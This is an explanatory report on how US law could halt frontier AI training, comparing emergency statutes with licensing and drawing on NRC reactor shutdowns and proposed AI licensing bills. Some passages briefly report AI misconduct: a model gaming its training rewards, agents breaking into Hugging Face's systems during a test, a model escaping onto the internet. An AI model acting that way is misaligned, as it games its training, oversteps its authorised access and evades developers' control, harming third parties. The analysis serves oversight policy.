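# Licensing or Emergency Powers: The Legal Basis for Halting Frontier AI Training

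## What does a government need the law to let it do when it halts AI training?

A halt to frontier AI training is a legally binding order that makes one or more developers stop building or improving their most advanced models. Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their time, and laws usually identify them by the computing power or money used to train them, or by what they can do. A government could base such an order on two kinds of law. Emergency statutes give the executive extra powers once the President has declared an emergency or made a similar finding. A licensing regime forbids an activity without a regulator's permission, which the regulator can later suspend, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. American law matters most because most of the leading developers are American, and Congress has passed no law that licenses AI training.

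### What stops when a run stops

A training run is the computation that produces a model or develops it further. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which thousands of specialised chips adjust over weeks or months until the model performs well. The first stage, pretraining, works through a huge body of data and gives the model its basic abilities. It is also the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The next stage is reinforcement learning, which Fortune (2026) describes as trial and error in pursuit of a reward.

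A government would know where to direct an order to stop a frontier training run, because few companies can pay for one and the machinery is hard to hide. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Stopping a training run need not destroy it, because engineers save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, and can restart from one. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A halted company mostly loses time, plus the cost of keeping its chips idle.

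OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily paused some of their training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer. OpenAI paused again in September, after a configuration error let a research model onto the internet, and resumed eleven days later, on 1 October (company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026)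 reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

These pauses show that stopping is technically feasible, but they are weaker evidence that companies will stop when a government thinks they should. Each company chose what to pause, what to leave running and when to restart. Pausing was also expensive, and OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research". In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted.

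A harder case is a company that is six weeks into a three-month training run at a data centre whose location is publicly known. The company has broken no rule and wants to continue, but the government decides that all runs of this kind must stop.

### Why blocking a release is a different order

The government could let the training run continue but forbid the company to release the finished model. That would be a deployment block, which is legally distinct from a halt. For example, an export-control order took two models offline in June 2026, but taking a model offline does not stop the training of its successor.

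A government would want more than the power to block deployment because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. The July break-in, for example, happened during testing. OpenAI treats unauthorised action by a model as a danger during internal development as well as after release.

Much existing law applies when something is sold or transferred. Export rules apply when software or chips go to a foreign country or a foreign person, and consumer protection law applies to commercial practices that injure customers. A training run inside the company's own building may involve no sale, export or customer, so many of the usual statutes provide little basis for halting it.

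A free speech objection looks weaker against a halt to training than against a ban on publishing a model. A publication ban may be a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens, and American courts are very hostile to those. In the 1990s they struck down export rules that kept people from publishing encryption software, a history set out in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum on what the US government could do without new legislation. The memorandum also gives the counter-argument that model weights may deserve less protection than source code because they instruct a computer and no human can read them. That question remains open. A company ordered to halt training could argue that building a model is expressive work too, but nobody outside the company can see the computation.

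### Why the order needs a statute

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the officials who work for him. It binds those officials, but it binds a private company only where Congress or the Constitution has given the President power over what the company is doing.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no such power. No statute gave it to him, and Congress had considered granting a seizure power a few years earlier and decided against it. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. The President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when he goes against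 what Congress has decided. When Congress has been silent, his power is uncertain. A President who stopped the Monday run on his own authority would, at best, have uncertain power to do so.

Recent federal AI policy shows what an administration can do without such a law. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 "asks" companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*), and it concerns release, not training. Leading AI companies later signed an accord with the White House that sets agreed deadlines, including an external auditor by the end of December and a board-level review by the end of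 January 2027 (The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's unpublished framework for AI models a "de facto" licensing system. Unless a statute backs such a framework, a company that ignores it breaks no law, though it may risk other consequences.

For the Monday order, a statute would have to do several separate jobs:

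- It must reach computation inside a company's own data centre, with no sale or export involved.
- It must allow an order against a company that has done nothing wrong.
- It must let the order bind at once, with any hearing held afterwards. Lawyers call this an immediately effective order.
- It must attach a penalty to carrying on.

Under the emergency route, the government would look for all of these powers in laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. When the President declares an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, the declaration unlocks powers in other statutes, but the President still needs one whose wording covers the training run. Presidents have mostly used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which was the sole or main statute in 65 of 71 emergencies since 1976, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. That act covers transactions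 that involve a foreign country or national, and the threat must come at least in substantial part from abroad, so it fits poorly when an American company trains a model in Texas.

Today a company may train any model unless a law forbids it. If training required a licence, the regulator could halt a run by suspending the licence, which would make continuing unlawful. The memorandum distinguishes licences for AI hardware, for creating models and for distributing them. The licence would have to cover creating models, because a regulator who controls only distribution can't suspend a run. The memorandum also concludes that existing law cannot supply a full licensing regime, so Congress would have to create one before the government needed to halt a run.

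### One company, or all of them

Halts come in two kinds, and the law treats them differently. A halt for cause names one company and is based on something specific to that company, such as a broken rule or a training run that has become dangerous. A general halt, such as the Monday order, binds every developer, including those that have done nothing wrong.

If a government's decision depends on facts about one party, that party must have a chance to dispute them. People affected by a decision that applies to everyone alike are protected mostly by politics and the procedure for making rules. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in two Denver tax cases. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged individual landowners for paving a street, and the Court held that each was entitled to a hearing on the amount. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915),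 the state had raised the valuation of all property in Denver by 40 per cent, and the Court held that the owners had no constitutional right to individual hearings.

That procedure can be slow. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then waits 30 days before the final rule takes effect. A letter to a single company can be faster. In August 2022 the Commerce Department sent the chipmaker Nvidia a letter imposing a new licence requirement, effective at once, on certain exports to China and Russia. When the department tightened its chip controls by a general rule in October 2023, it had to waive the 30-day wait to bring the rule into force within days.

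Bills pending in Congress provide for both halts for cause and general halts. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That would be a halt for cause, although the cause is danger rather than misconduct. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose a general halt, pausing all advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks.

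An international agreement would call for a general halt, because if one laboratory stops while its rivals continue, it falls behind and the world is little safer. For this reason, a proposal summarised by Fudan University would have frontier laboratories in several countries suspend work together, subject to verification. Anthropic similarly says that a company can slow its own work alone, but it thinks slowing the whole field requires coordination with government. However, a promise to another country does not by itself bind an American company. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaty obligations have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and that the President cannot supply that force on his own. A government that had signed a pause agreement could therefore be obliged to stop a training run without having the domestic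 legal authority to do so.

For the same reason, a licensing law could fail on the Monday if Congress carelessly limited licence suspensions to cases where a company has committed a violation, because the company in the example has committed none.

### How a court would review the order

A company that challenges a halt order in court must first show standing, meaning that the order caused it a real injury that the court can put right. A company whose training run was stopped can show this easily. Outsiders would find it harder, especially a campaign group that wanted a court to make the government impose a halt.

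The company would probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them. A judge can set aside an agency's decision if it goes beyond what the statute allows, if the agency skipped a required procedure, or if its reasoning does not hold together (lawyers say "arbitrary and capricious"). The Act does not cover the President, so the company would sue the department that carries out his order. The steel companies did much the same when they sued Sawyer, Truman's commerce secretary. The company could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. Stopping every frontier training run in the country would plausibly be such a decision.

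A full case can take many months, and the run had six weeks left, so the first dispute would be over whether the halt applies while the case continues. The company would ask for a preliminary injunction, which blocks the order during the case, or for a stay, which suspends the order's effect. The judge would weigh whether the company is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that no later judgment can repair, how that harm compares with the harm to the government, and where the public interest lies. If the judge blocks the halt, the government can ask a higher court to suspend that ruling, so training might stop and start more than once.

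A recent California proposal would let state officials stop a dangerous model with an order that takes effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court for a temporary injunction, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature has not yet approved the proposal.

Both sides have an argument about irreparable harm. The government can argue that the checkpoint is saved and the company can resume training from it. The company can answer that it can't recover the lost time, and it could quote Amodei, who called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It can also point out that the Administrative Procedure Act offers no money damages, so even if it wins, it can't recover the cost of the idle chips under that statute. If the judge leaves the halt in place,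 the run's planned finishing date will probably pass before any court decides whether the order was lawful.

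## How does the Nuclear Regulatory Commission order a reactor to shut down?

In the United States, nobody may run a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power. The NRC can stop a reactor by suspending its owner's licence, even if the owner has broken no rule. The order can take effect immediately, and the hearing can come later. A government would want all of these powers for the Monday order, and the NRC has used such powers since the 1970s.

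### The law behind the order

Section 101 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful to possess or use a reactor except under a licence. The NRC can therefore stop a plant by suspending its licence, without first having to persuade a judge that the plant is dangerous.

Section 161 lets the Commission issue orders it considers necessary to protect health or reduce danger to life and property. The Commission consists of up to five presidential appointees who head the agency, and their independence from the White House has been in dispute since 2025. The agency relies on Section 161 when it orders a company to stop, according to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), a rule on how companies may contest such orders.

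Section 186 lists the grounds for revoking a licence. Some involve fault, such as a false statement in the application or a breach of the licence's terms. But the Commission may also revoke a licence if it learns of conditions that would have justified refusing it. A company that has done everything the NRC asked could therefore lose its licence if engineers later discovered a flaw in the plant's design. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public health, the Commission may enter a plant and run it before going through the usual procedures, provided it pays compensation.

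Section 189 entitles anyone whose interests may be affected by a suspension to a hearing on request, but it does not require the NRC to hold the hearing before the suspension starts.

A more general provision of the Administrative Procedure Act, 5 U.S.C. 558(c), applies to licences from every federal agency. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend a licence, it must normally warn the holder in writing and give the holder a chance to comply. The agency may skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The NRC treats this exception as express authority for orders that take effect immediately. Without such an exception, an AI company with six weeks of training left could spend much of that time showing the regulator how it intended to comply.

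### From the order to the hearing

The NRC follows the procedure in 10 CFR 2.202, whose current text is online as the eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*. An order must set out either the violations that the NRC alleges or the "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that it thinks justify the action, so the NRC can order a shutdown without alleging a violation.

The order must also state when it takes effect. Usually the owner can contest it before that date. The NRC may make the order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that a violation was wilful, but it must give its reasons.

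The owner normally has 20 days to answer the order under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and to demand a hearing. Anyone else the order may harm can request a hearing within the same 20 days. The owner can also file a motion challenging only the order's immediate effect, on the ground that the NRC acted on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff must respond to that motion within five days, and the agency's judges generally decide it within 15.

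The reactor stays off while the judges consider the motion, because they have no power to pause the order during that time. Even if they side with the owner, their ruling has no effect until the Commission has acted on it. If they side with the staff, their ruling is the agency's final decision on whether the order takes effect immediately, and the owner can ask a federal court of appeals to review it.

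The regulation used to be unclear about who had to prove what, and one NRC judge worried that it might require the target of an order to show that the order was baseless. The 2015 rule resolved this by dividing the burden. The owner has the "burden of going forward", which means it must start the challenge and produce evidence. The staff have the "burden of persuasion", which means they must convince the judges that adequate evidence supports both the order and its immediate effect.

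An NRC licensing board explained in 2005 that adequate evidence must be reliable, probative and substantial, but need not be "preponderant". At this stage, the staff therefore don't have to show that they are more likely right than wrong. This standard suits a danger that cannot wait for a full hearing, but it also means that a plant could stand idle for months on evidence that later proves too weak. The NRC acknowledged in 1992 that someone could lose a job because of an immediate order while the case was still going on, and it decided that safety mattered more.

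### One computer error and five plants

In March 1979, when 70 nuclear plants had operating licences by the NRC's count, the NRC used this power against five reactors at once. The five were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, Maine Yankee, FitzPatrick in New York, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had designed the pipes of all five with the same computer program, which contained a mistake.

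An earthquake shakes a pipe sideways and up and down. The program calculated the load from each movement and added the two with their plus and minus signs, so loads in opposite directions cancelled out. If the sideways movement put a load of 10 on a support and the vertical movement put a load of 8 on it in the other direction, the program would record a load of 2. Engineers usually either add the sizes, which gives 18, or take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives about 13. According to Devanney, in *without regard to economic and social*, a critic's account of the episode, the program put the earthquake loads at between a third and a sixth of their proper value.

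The NRC took months to find the mistake, according to a chronology it sent to Congress (NRC, 1979). Beaver Valley's owner reported a problem with some pipe supports on 26 October 1978. Within days, an NRC inspector asked whether the error also affected other systems and other plants. He got no good answer, and in early winter he telephoned the plant on four working days in a row. On 6 December the owner reported that it had satisfactorily completed its corrective action, but the inspector kept asking. In January his office sent its concerns to headquarters, where they went unaddressed for two weeks because nobody had formally handed the matter over.

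In early March the NRC asked to see one of the computer runs. Stone & Webster had a policy of not handing over such data, so it agreed to bring a run to a meeting at the NRC's offices in Bethesda, Maryland. The staff saw at that meeting, on 8 March, how the program added the loads.

On 9 March the NRC alerted the other owners and sent engineers to Stone & Webster's offices in Boston, and Beaver Valley's owner voluntarily stopped generating power. By 12 March the engineers had confirmed that some of Beaver Valley's pipes would be under more stress than the safety code allowed. The next day Harold Denton, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, proposed the shutdowns and the commissioners agreed.

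Denton (1979) signed orders for the Surry reactors that gave Virginia Electric and Power Company 48 hours to put the running unit into cold shutdown, in which the reactor is off and its cooling water is below boiling point. The company had 20 days to answer or ask for a hearing. Denton based the orders on the "potential for serious adverse effects" if an earthquake struck, and did not accuse the company of breaking a rule. The NRC's *Order to Show Cause* for Beaver Valley gave the same deadlines, although that reactor had already stopped. On 14 March the owners confirmed that all five plants would be cold by 10:40 the following evening. Virginia Electric later wrote in its *Report on the Reanalysis of Safety Related Piping Systems* (1979) that it had met the deadline.

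The NRC ordered the shutdowns five days after the mistake was found, and the plants took two more days to comply. But finding the mistake had taken 19 weeks from the first report. A training run with six weeks left at the time of that report would have finished long before then.

The NRC had considered milder measures. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told Congress that running the reactors at lower power would not have reduced the stress in the pipes. An earthquake watch would not have helped because nobody could forecast earthquakes accurately, and extra staff would not have made the pipes stronger. Denton told a Maine businessman, who had sent President Carter a telegram about the shutdowns, that an earthquake that was not extremely unlikely could have caused an accident and also disabled the systems meant to deal with it.

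Kenneke (1979), in *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, an internal NRC memo, estimated that replacing the power lost to the shutdowns cost between $160,000 and $450,000 a day at each plant. Much of that power would come from burning oil, which was scarce that year. The table gives each reactor's generating capacity, when Kenneke thought it might restart if all went well, and when the NRC lifted its suspension.

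| Reactor | Capacity (megawatts) | Best-case restart, as estimated in April 1979 | Suspension lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | 790 | End of April | 24 May 1979 |
| FitzPatrick | 821 | Late May or early June | 14 August 1979 |
| Surry 1 | About 788 | Late May or early June | 22 August 1979 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | 852 | Mid to late May | Reanalysis still under way on 3 August 1979 |
| Surry 2 | About 788 | Late May or early June | 26 March 1980 |

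Together the five reactors could produce about 4,000 megawatts. Surry 2 was already off for repairs to its steam generators when the order came, so its restart date is a poor measure of how long the piping work took. The other four missed the April estimates, three of them by more than two months. Beaver Valley's owner tried to shorten the wait with a *Request to Modify the Commission's March 13, 1979 "Order to Show Cause"*. It proposed to run the reactor for six or seven weeks, until refueling, and finish the remaining work then.

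According to Kenneke's memo, the NRC's lawyers thought it was "by no means clear" whether the agency could have let the plants run because the country needed the electricity. They concluded that the NRC had to decide mainly on public health and safety, and had no authority to weigh broad economic factors such as demand for imported oil. It could allow a plant to run before all the repairs were complete, but only if this created no undue risk. Once the plant met the minimum safety standard, the NRC could consider cost as a reason not to require extra measures.

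The agency also acted without estimating how likely a disaster was. Its seismologists thought an earthquake of the size engineers plan for in normal operation would strike a typical eastern site once every 200 to 400 years, and nuclear designs had large safety margins. But nobody at the NRC weighed the risk of running the plants for a few more months against the cost of stopping them, partly because the consequences of a severe earthquake were so hard to predict. The NRC did not need that calculation because the owners had to show that their plants met the standard. A regulator that had to prove a probability of disaster before every halt would find the power much harder to use.

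Later inspections partly supported the NRC. The NRC's *Order* lifting the suspension of Surry 2 lists 62 pipe calculations that the owner had to redo. Seventeen led to physical changes, seven of them because an earthquake would have overloaded the supports. So most of the pipes were strong enough, but some supports were not. Time's *A long, arduous cooldown at Three Mile Island* reports that a small earthquake shook Maine Yankee that spring and did no damage.

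In its April 1979 *Licensee's Answer to Show Cause Orders*, Surry's owner, Virginia Electric and Power Company, disputed the need for an immediate shutdown and put the cost of replacement fuel for Surry 1 at $11 million to $12 million a month. It argued that an emergency suspension must end when the emergency does, and quoted a 1973 decision by the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that called such action a "drastic procedure". But the company had already begun redoing the calculations, and neither it nor anyone else asked for a hearing on Surry 2, so no judge had to decide whether the NRC had enough evidence to shut that reactor.

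The NRC seems to have accepted that a suspension lasts only as long as the reason for it. Objectors wanted Maine Yankee to stay shut because of other safety questions and doubts about the local evacuation plan. The NRC refused because it had resolved the piping problem and saw no other danger serious enough to keep the plant closed. Similarly, a government would have difficulty maintaining a long halt to AI training if it had justified the halt by a defect that engineers could fix in three months.

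### When the NRC uses the power and when it holds back

An immediate shutdown is at the severe end of the NRC's enforcement options. For smaller matters, the NRC can send a notice of violation or impose a fine. At Beaver Valley, it once considered suspension, among other options, and proposed a $5,000 penalty.

The NRC can also order a shutdown with more notice. In July 1983 it gave the owners of five reactors 30 days to shut down and inspect cooling pipes for corrosion and cracks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. NRC experts had reported cracking at at least 11 other reactors. The commissioners allowed the 30 days even though Denton warned that a major leak could lead to a meltdown if owners left the corrosion alone.

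On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant did not restart until 1989, because the company first had to show that it had changed its management and the behaviour of its staff. Such changes are harder to verify than the strength of a pipe. The law covered how to start a shutdown in much more detail than what a company had to do to end one. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a review by Congress's audit office, judged the NRC's approach to restarts reasonable but called for criteria.

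The prospect of an order is sometimes enough to make an owner shut a reactor down. Lochbaum (2018) describes such a case in *Yankee Rowe and Reactor Vessel Safety*. Years of radiation had made the reactor vessel at Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, brittle, and nobody had good data on how brittle. In June 1991 two campaign groups petitioned the NRC for an immediate shutdown. The agency refused at the end of July because it judged that the plant posed no undue risk, but it told the owner to resolve the uncertainties by April 1992. NRC staff found that the owner's plan for doing so relied on an unproven assumption about the reliability of the cooling pumps, and on 30 September they recommended a shutdown. The owner switched the reactor off on 1 October, the day before the commissioners were due to discuss the recommendation, and never restarted it.

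Lochbaum thinks the NRC got this about right. He wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the petitioners, so he had no obvious reason to praise the agency. Even so, the plant ran for four months after the petition, while the NRC knew it lacked the data to settle the question.

The NRC decided against ordering the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down, a decision it regretted and that could have turned out much worse. In August 2001 it asked owners of reactors of that type to check for cracks where tubes pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown in the spring. In November the NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant by 31 December, but they never issued it and instead agreed with the company on a shutdown date of 16 February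 2002.

When the reactor was off, workers found that acid from the cooling water had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the water. The plant stayed shut for two years.

The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported in December 2002 that concern about the company's finances had strongly influenced the decision to wait. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before ordering a shutdown, although its own rules required only adequate evidence. The NRC's chairman rejected the criticism. The agency's legal powers were much the same as in 1979, when it shut five plants over a calculation error.

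Critics see the same unevenness elsewhere. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019) contrasts the shutdowns at Beaver Valley, Maine Yankee and Surry with the NRC's decision to let Diablo Canyon in California keep running with unresolved gaps in its earthquake protection. The NRC's approach was somewhat uneven even in 1979. When it asked all plants about their computer programs that April, it learned that about two dozen had used some form of the faulty method. It required plants to recheck the equipment and upgrade it where necessary.

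### Has the NRC ever stopped every reactor?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has not ordered all operating reactors to shut down at once, but it has imposed new requirements on all of them at once without accusing their owners of wrongdoing. On 25 February 2002, after the September 11 attacks, it ordered all operating nuclear power plants to strengthen their security. On 12 March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, it ordered plants to prepare for the loss of power and cooling after an extreme natural event, and to install better instruments in the pools that hold spent fuel. Another order that day required stronger vents at reactors with designs similar to those at Fukushima. These orders took effect immediately, but they gave owners months or years to do the work, and the reactors kept running.

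After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the NRC relied more on agreement with reactor owners. It drew up requirements for operating reactors, obtained commitments from the owners and then made those commitments binding. The NRC's *Order Confirming Licensee Commitments on Post-TMI Related Issues* made the commitments for Surry binding. This method avoids litigation because an owner that consents to an order gives up its right to contest it, but it works only if the owner agrees.

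A Pennsylvania campaign group sought something closer to a general halt. The day after the accident, it petitioned the NRC to suspend the licence of every pressurised water reactor, the most common American type. The NRC's *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)* (1979) acknowledged the petition almost eight months later and promised a decision "within a reasonable time", but the reactors kept running.

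10 CFR 2.202 does not limit the NRC to a few plants at a time. The NRC could send the same order to every owner, as it did in 2002 and 2012, but a shutdown would need a reason that applied to all of them, as the faulty program did to the five plants in 1979. An order that changes the terms of a reactor licence may also have to satisfy the "backfit" rule, under which the NRC must normally show that a new requirement brings a substantial safety benefit worth its cost. It can skip that analysis if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public.

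The Monday order would go further than anything the NRC has done, because it would stop every licensee at once even though they share no defect that each company could fix. The nuclear cases show that American law can allow a regulator to shut down several blameless companies immediately, and to bind a whole industry without finding fault, but the NRC has never done both in one order.

### What makes the power usable

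In the 1979 case, a visiting inspector saw that a problem with a few supports might affect other plants, and he had the right to keep asking about it. The NRC's *Inspection and Enforcement* describes a plan, being carried out that same year, to station an inspector at every operating reactor. An inspector who works at a plant all year can notice things that its owner does not report.

The NRC could also check the answers it got. Owners had to report departures from their approved designs, and those reports started the investigation. When Stone & Webster finally showed its computer run, the agency had engineers who could understand it. Since the mid-1970s the NRC had been paying Brookhaven National Laboratory to prepare standard test problems for such programs, and in 1979 it used them to check the owners' proposed replacements. Even so, Stone & Webster's policy of keeping its data to itself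 was one reason the investigation took so long.

Inspectors cannot see everything, and the NRC has written that its system depends on companies and their employees acting with integrity and candour. The agency did not always get this at Davis-Besse. In January 2006 it barred David Geisen, a former employee there, from the nuclear industry for five years, with immediate effect, for allegedly helping to give the NRC information he knew was incomplete or inaccurate. A federal jury later convicted him of making false statements. But the NRC's licensing board, which applied a stricter test of what he had known, ruled in his favour in August 2009, more than three and a half years into the ban.

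Most owners have good reason to cooperate anyway. They expect to deal with the NRC for decades, and they need its approval to change or extend their licences, or to restart after a suspension. Yankee Rowe's owner was hoping to run its reactor for another 20 years when the NRC's staff began to oppose its operation. Surry's owner redid its calculations even though it thought the NRC was wrong. Electricity Forum's *PSEG gets go-ahead to reopen A-plant* describes a New Jersey company that did not legally need permission to restart its reactor but agreed to wait for it.

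## What would a licence to train a frontier model look like?

A training licence would let a developer carry out a very large training run under conditions set by a regulator. The law would have to specify who must apply, what they must show, what they must do during the run, when the regulator may suspend the licence, and how the developer can appeal. Three American proposals cover parts of this, but all leave important gaps.

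The campaign group ControlAI has proposed the scheme most like nuclear licensing. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2023 to study advanced AI, into an independent agency run by commissioners from both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 to create a new cabinet department instead. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would make AI companies obtain a federal charter, as national banks do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). She released it on 1 October as a framework, not as a bill.

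### Who has to apply

ControlAI would require any developer to get a licence before training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The Sanders-Casar bill uses the same threshold to define advanced AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained above this threshold poses systemic risk.

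Frontier developers now pass that threshold very early in a run. An Nvidia H100, launched in 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. A site with 100,000 H100s, about the number of chips OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, would reach 10^25 operations in 28 hours at full speed, or in about three days at a more realistic 40 per cent or so. The threshold would easily cover the Monday run, but it would also cover many models well behind the frontier.

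A higher threshold would spare smaller developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below any fixed threshold. ControlAI would have a board of experts set the thresholds. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the head of the new department alone would update the criteria, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*.

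The law also has to specify when developers must apply. A law that covered only models trained with 10^25 operations might let a developer start training without permission, because no such model exists until the developer has performed those operations. ControlAI avoids this problem by covering developers who aim to exceed the threshold.

Under Jayapal's framework, the approval a company needs would depend on its valuation rather than the size of its training runs. A new National AI Charter Authority would charter companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would have to approve larger ones. Every leading developer is worth far more than $1 billion, so all of them would need approval from Congress. The framework does not define "AI company", and a company's valuation is a poor indicator of what it is training.

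Whether a licence covers a company or a single training run affects how easily a regulator can order a halt. If a developer has one charter for all its activities, suspending it could also shut down products that millions of people use. A regulator would probably hesitate to do that, much as concern about Davis-Besse's finances made the NRC hesitate. A separate permit for each run would let the regulator stop the training without shutting down the products.

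### What the applicant has to show

Under ControlAI's proposal, applicants would submit detailed plans for managing the risks of developing and deploying the model, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risk. The Sanders-Casar bill would also require plans before development starts, and final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Jayapal would have companies demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government testing facilities before release, which is a demanding test but takes place after training has finished.

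The main difficulty with licensing training is that there is no model to test before a run. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023), an early paper that discussed licensing as one option, raised this problem. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so regulators first need safety standards and a way to see what developers are doing.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether governments could regulate frontier AI as they regulate medicines. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run experiments on its product and the government bases its permission at least partly on the results. They concluded that copying drug regulation directly would work badly for AI. The product is hard to define, since several companies may help to build, adapt and run a model. The possible harms are also too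 poorly understood for anyone to estimate their probabilities reliably. A drug regulator can count the heart attacks in a trial, but an AI regulator has no comparable measure of the chance that a half-trained model will escape its developer's control.

Salvador (2024) is more hopeful in *Certified Safe*, which sets out an approval system for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need one permission to begin large-scale training and another to deploy the model, and monitoring would continue after release. Salvador acknowledges that regulators would find it hard to specify when a model is ready for deployment and to design reliable experiments. These problems are worse when the regulator is deciding whether to permit training, because it has to rely on forecasts, tests of the developer's previous models and the developer's record.

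To judge a run that had already started, a regulator would need to know at least:

- what the developer expected the model to be able to do, and whether tests of the latest checkpoint agree;
- how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities, since a weak test can make a capable model look harmless;
- what the model can reach while it trains, such as the internet, the company's code or other computers;
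- who could copy the weights, and how the company would find out.

The tests of checkpoints are useful, but a checkpoint from week six may do badly on a test that the finished model would pass easily, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's use of what it learned in pretraining. A regulator would have to allow for that improvement, and the developer could fairly object that the allowance was a guess.

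Drug regulation offers a useful precedent for stopping an experiment before anyone knows the result. Under 21 CFR 312.42, the US Food and Drug Administration can impose a "clinical hold", which delays a proposed trial or suspends one under way. One ground is that patients face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. The agency can impose the hold by telephone and explain it in writing later. It does not have to show that the drug is harmful, because the trial exists to find that out. But the agency usually has animal studies and results from earlier patients, and it can compare the risk with what doctors accept for similar diseases. An AI regulator would have much less to compare a training run with.

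### What happens during the run

Reports have to reach the regulator while it can still act on them. Jayapal's framework would require executives to certify safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury. A developer could start a three-month run the day after one certification and have almost finished by the next. A training licence would need to require reports during the run, for example whenever a checkpoint does unexpectedly well on a dangerous task, and an immediate report if the model acts without authorisation.

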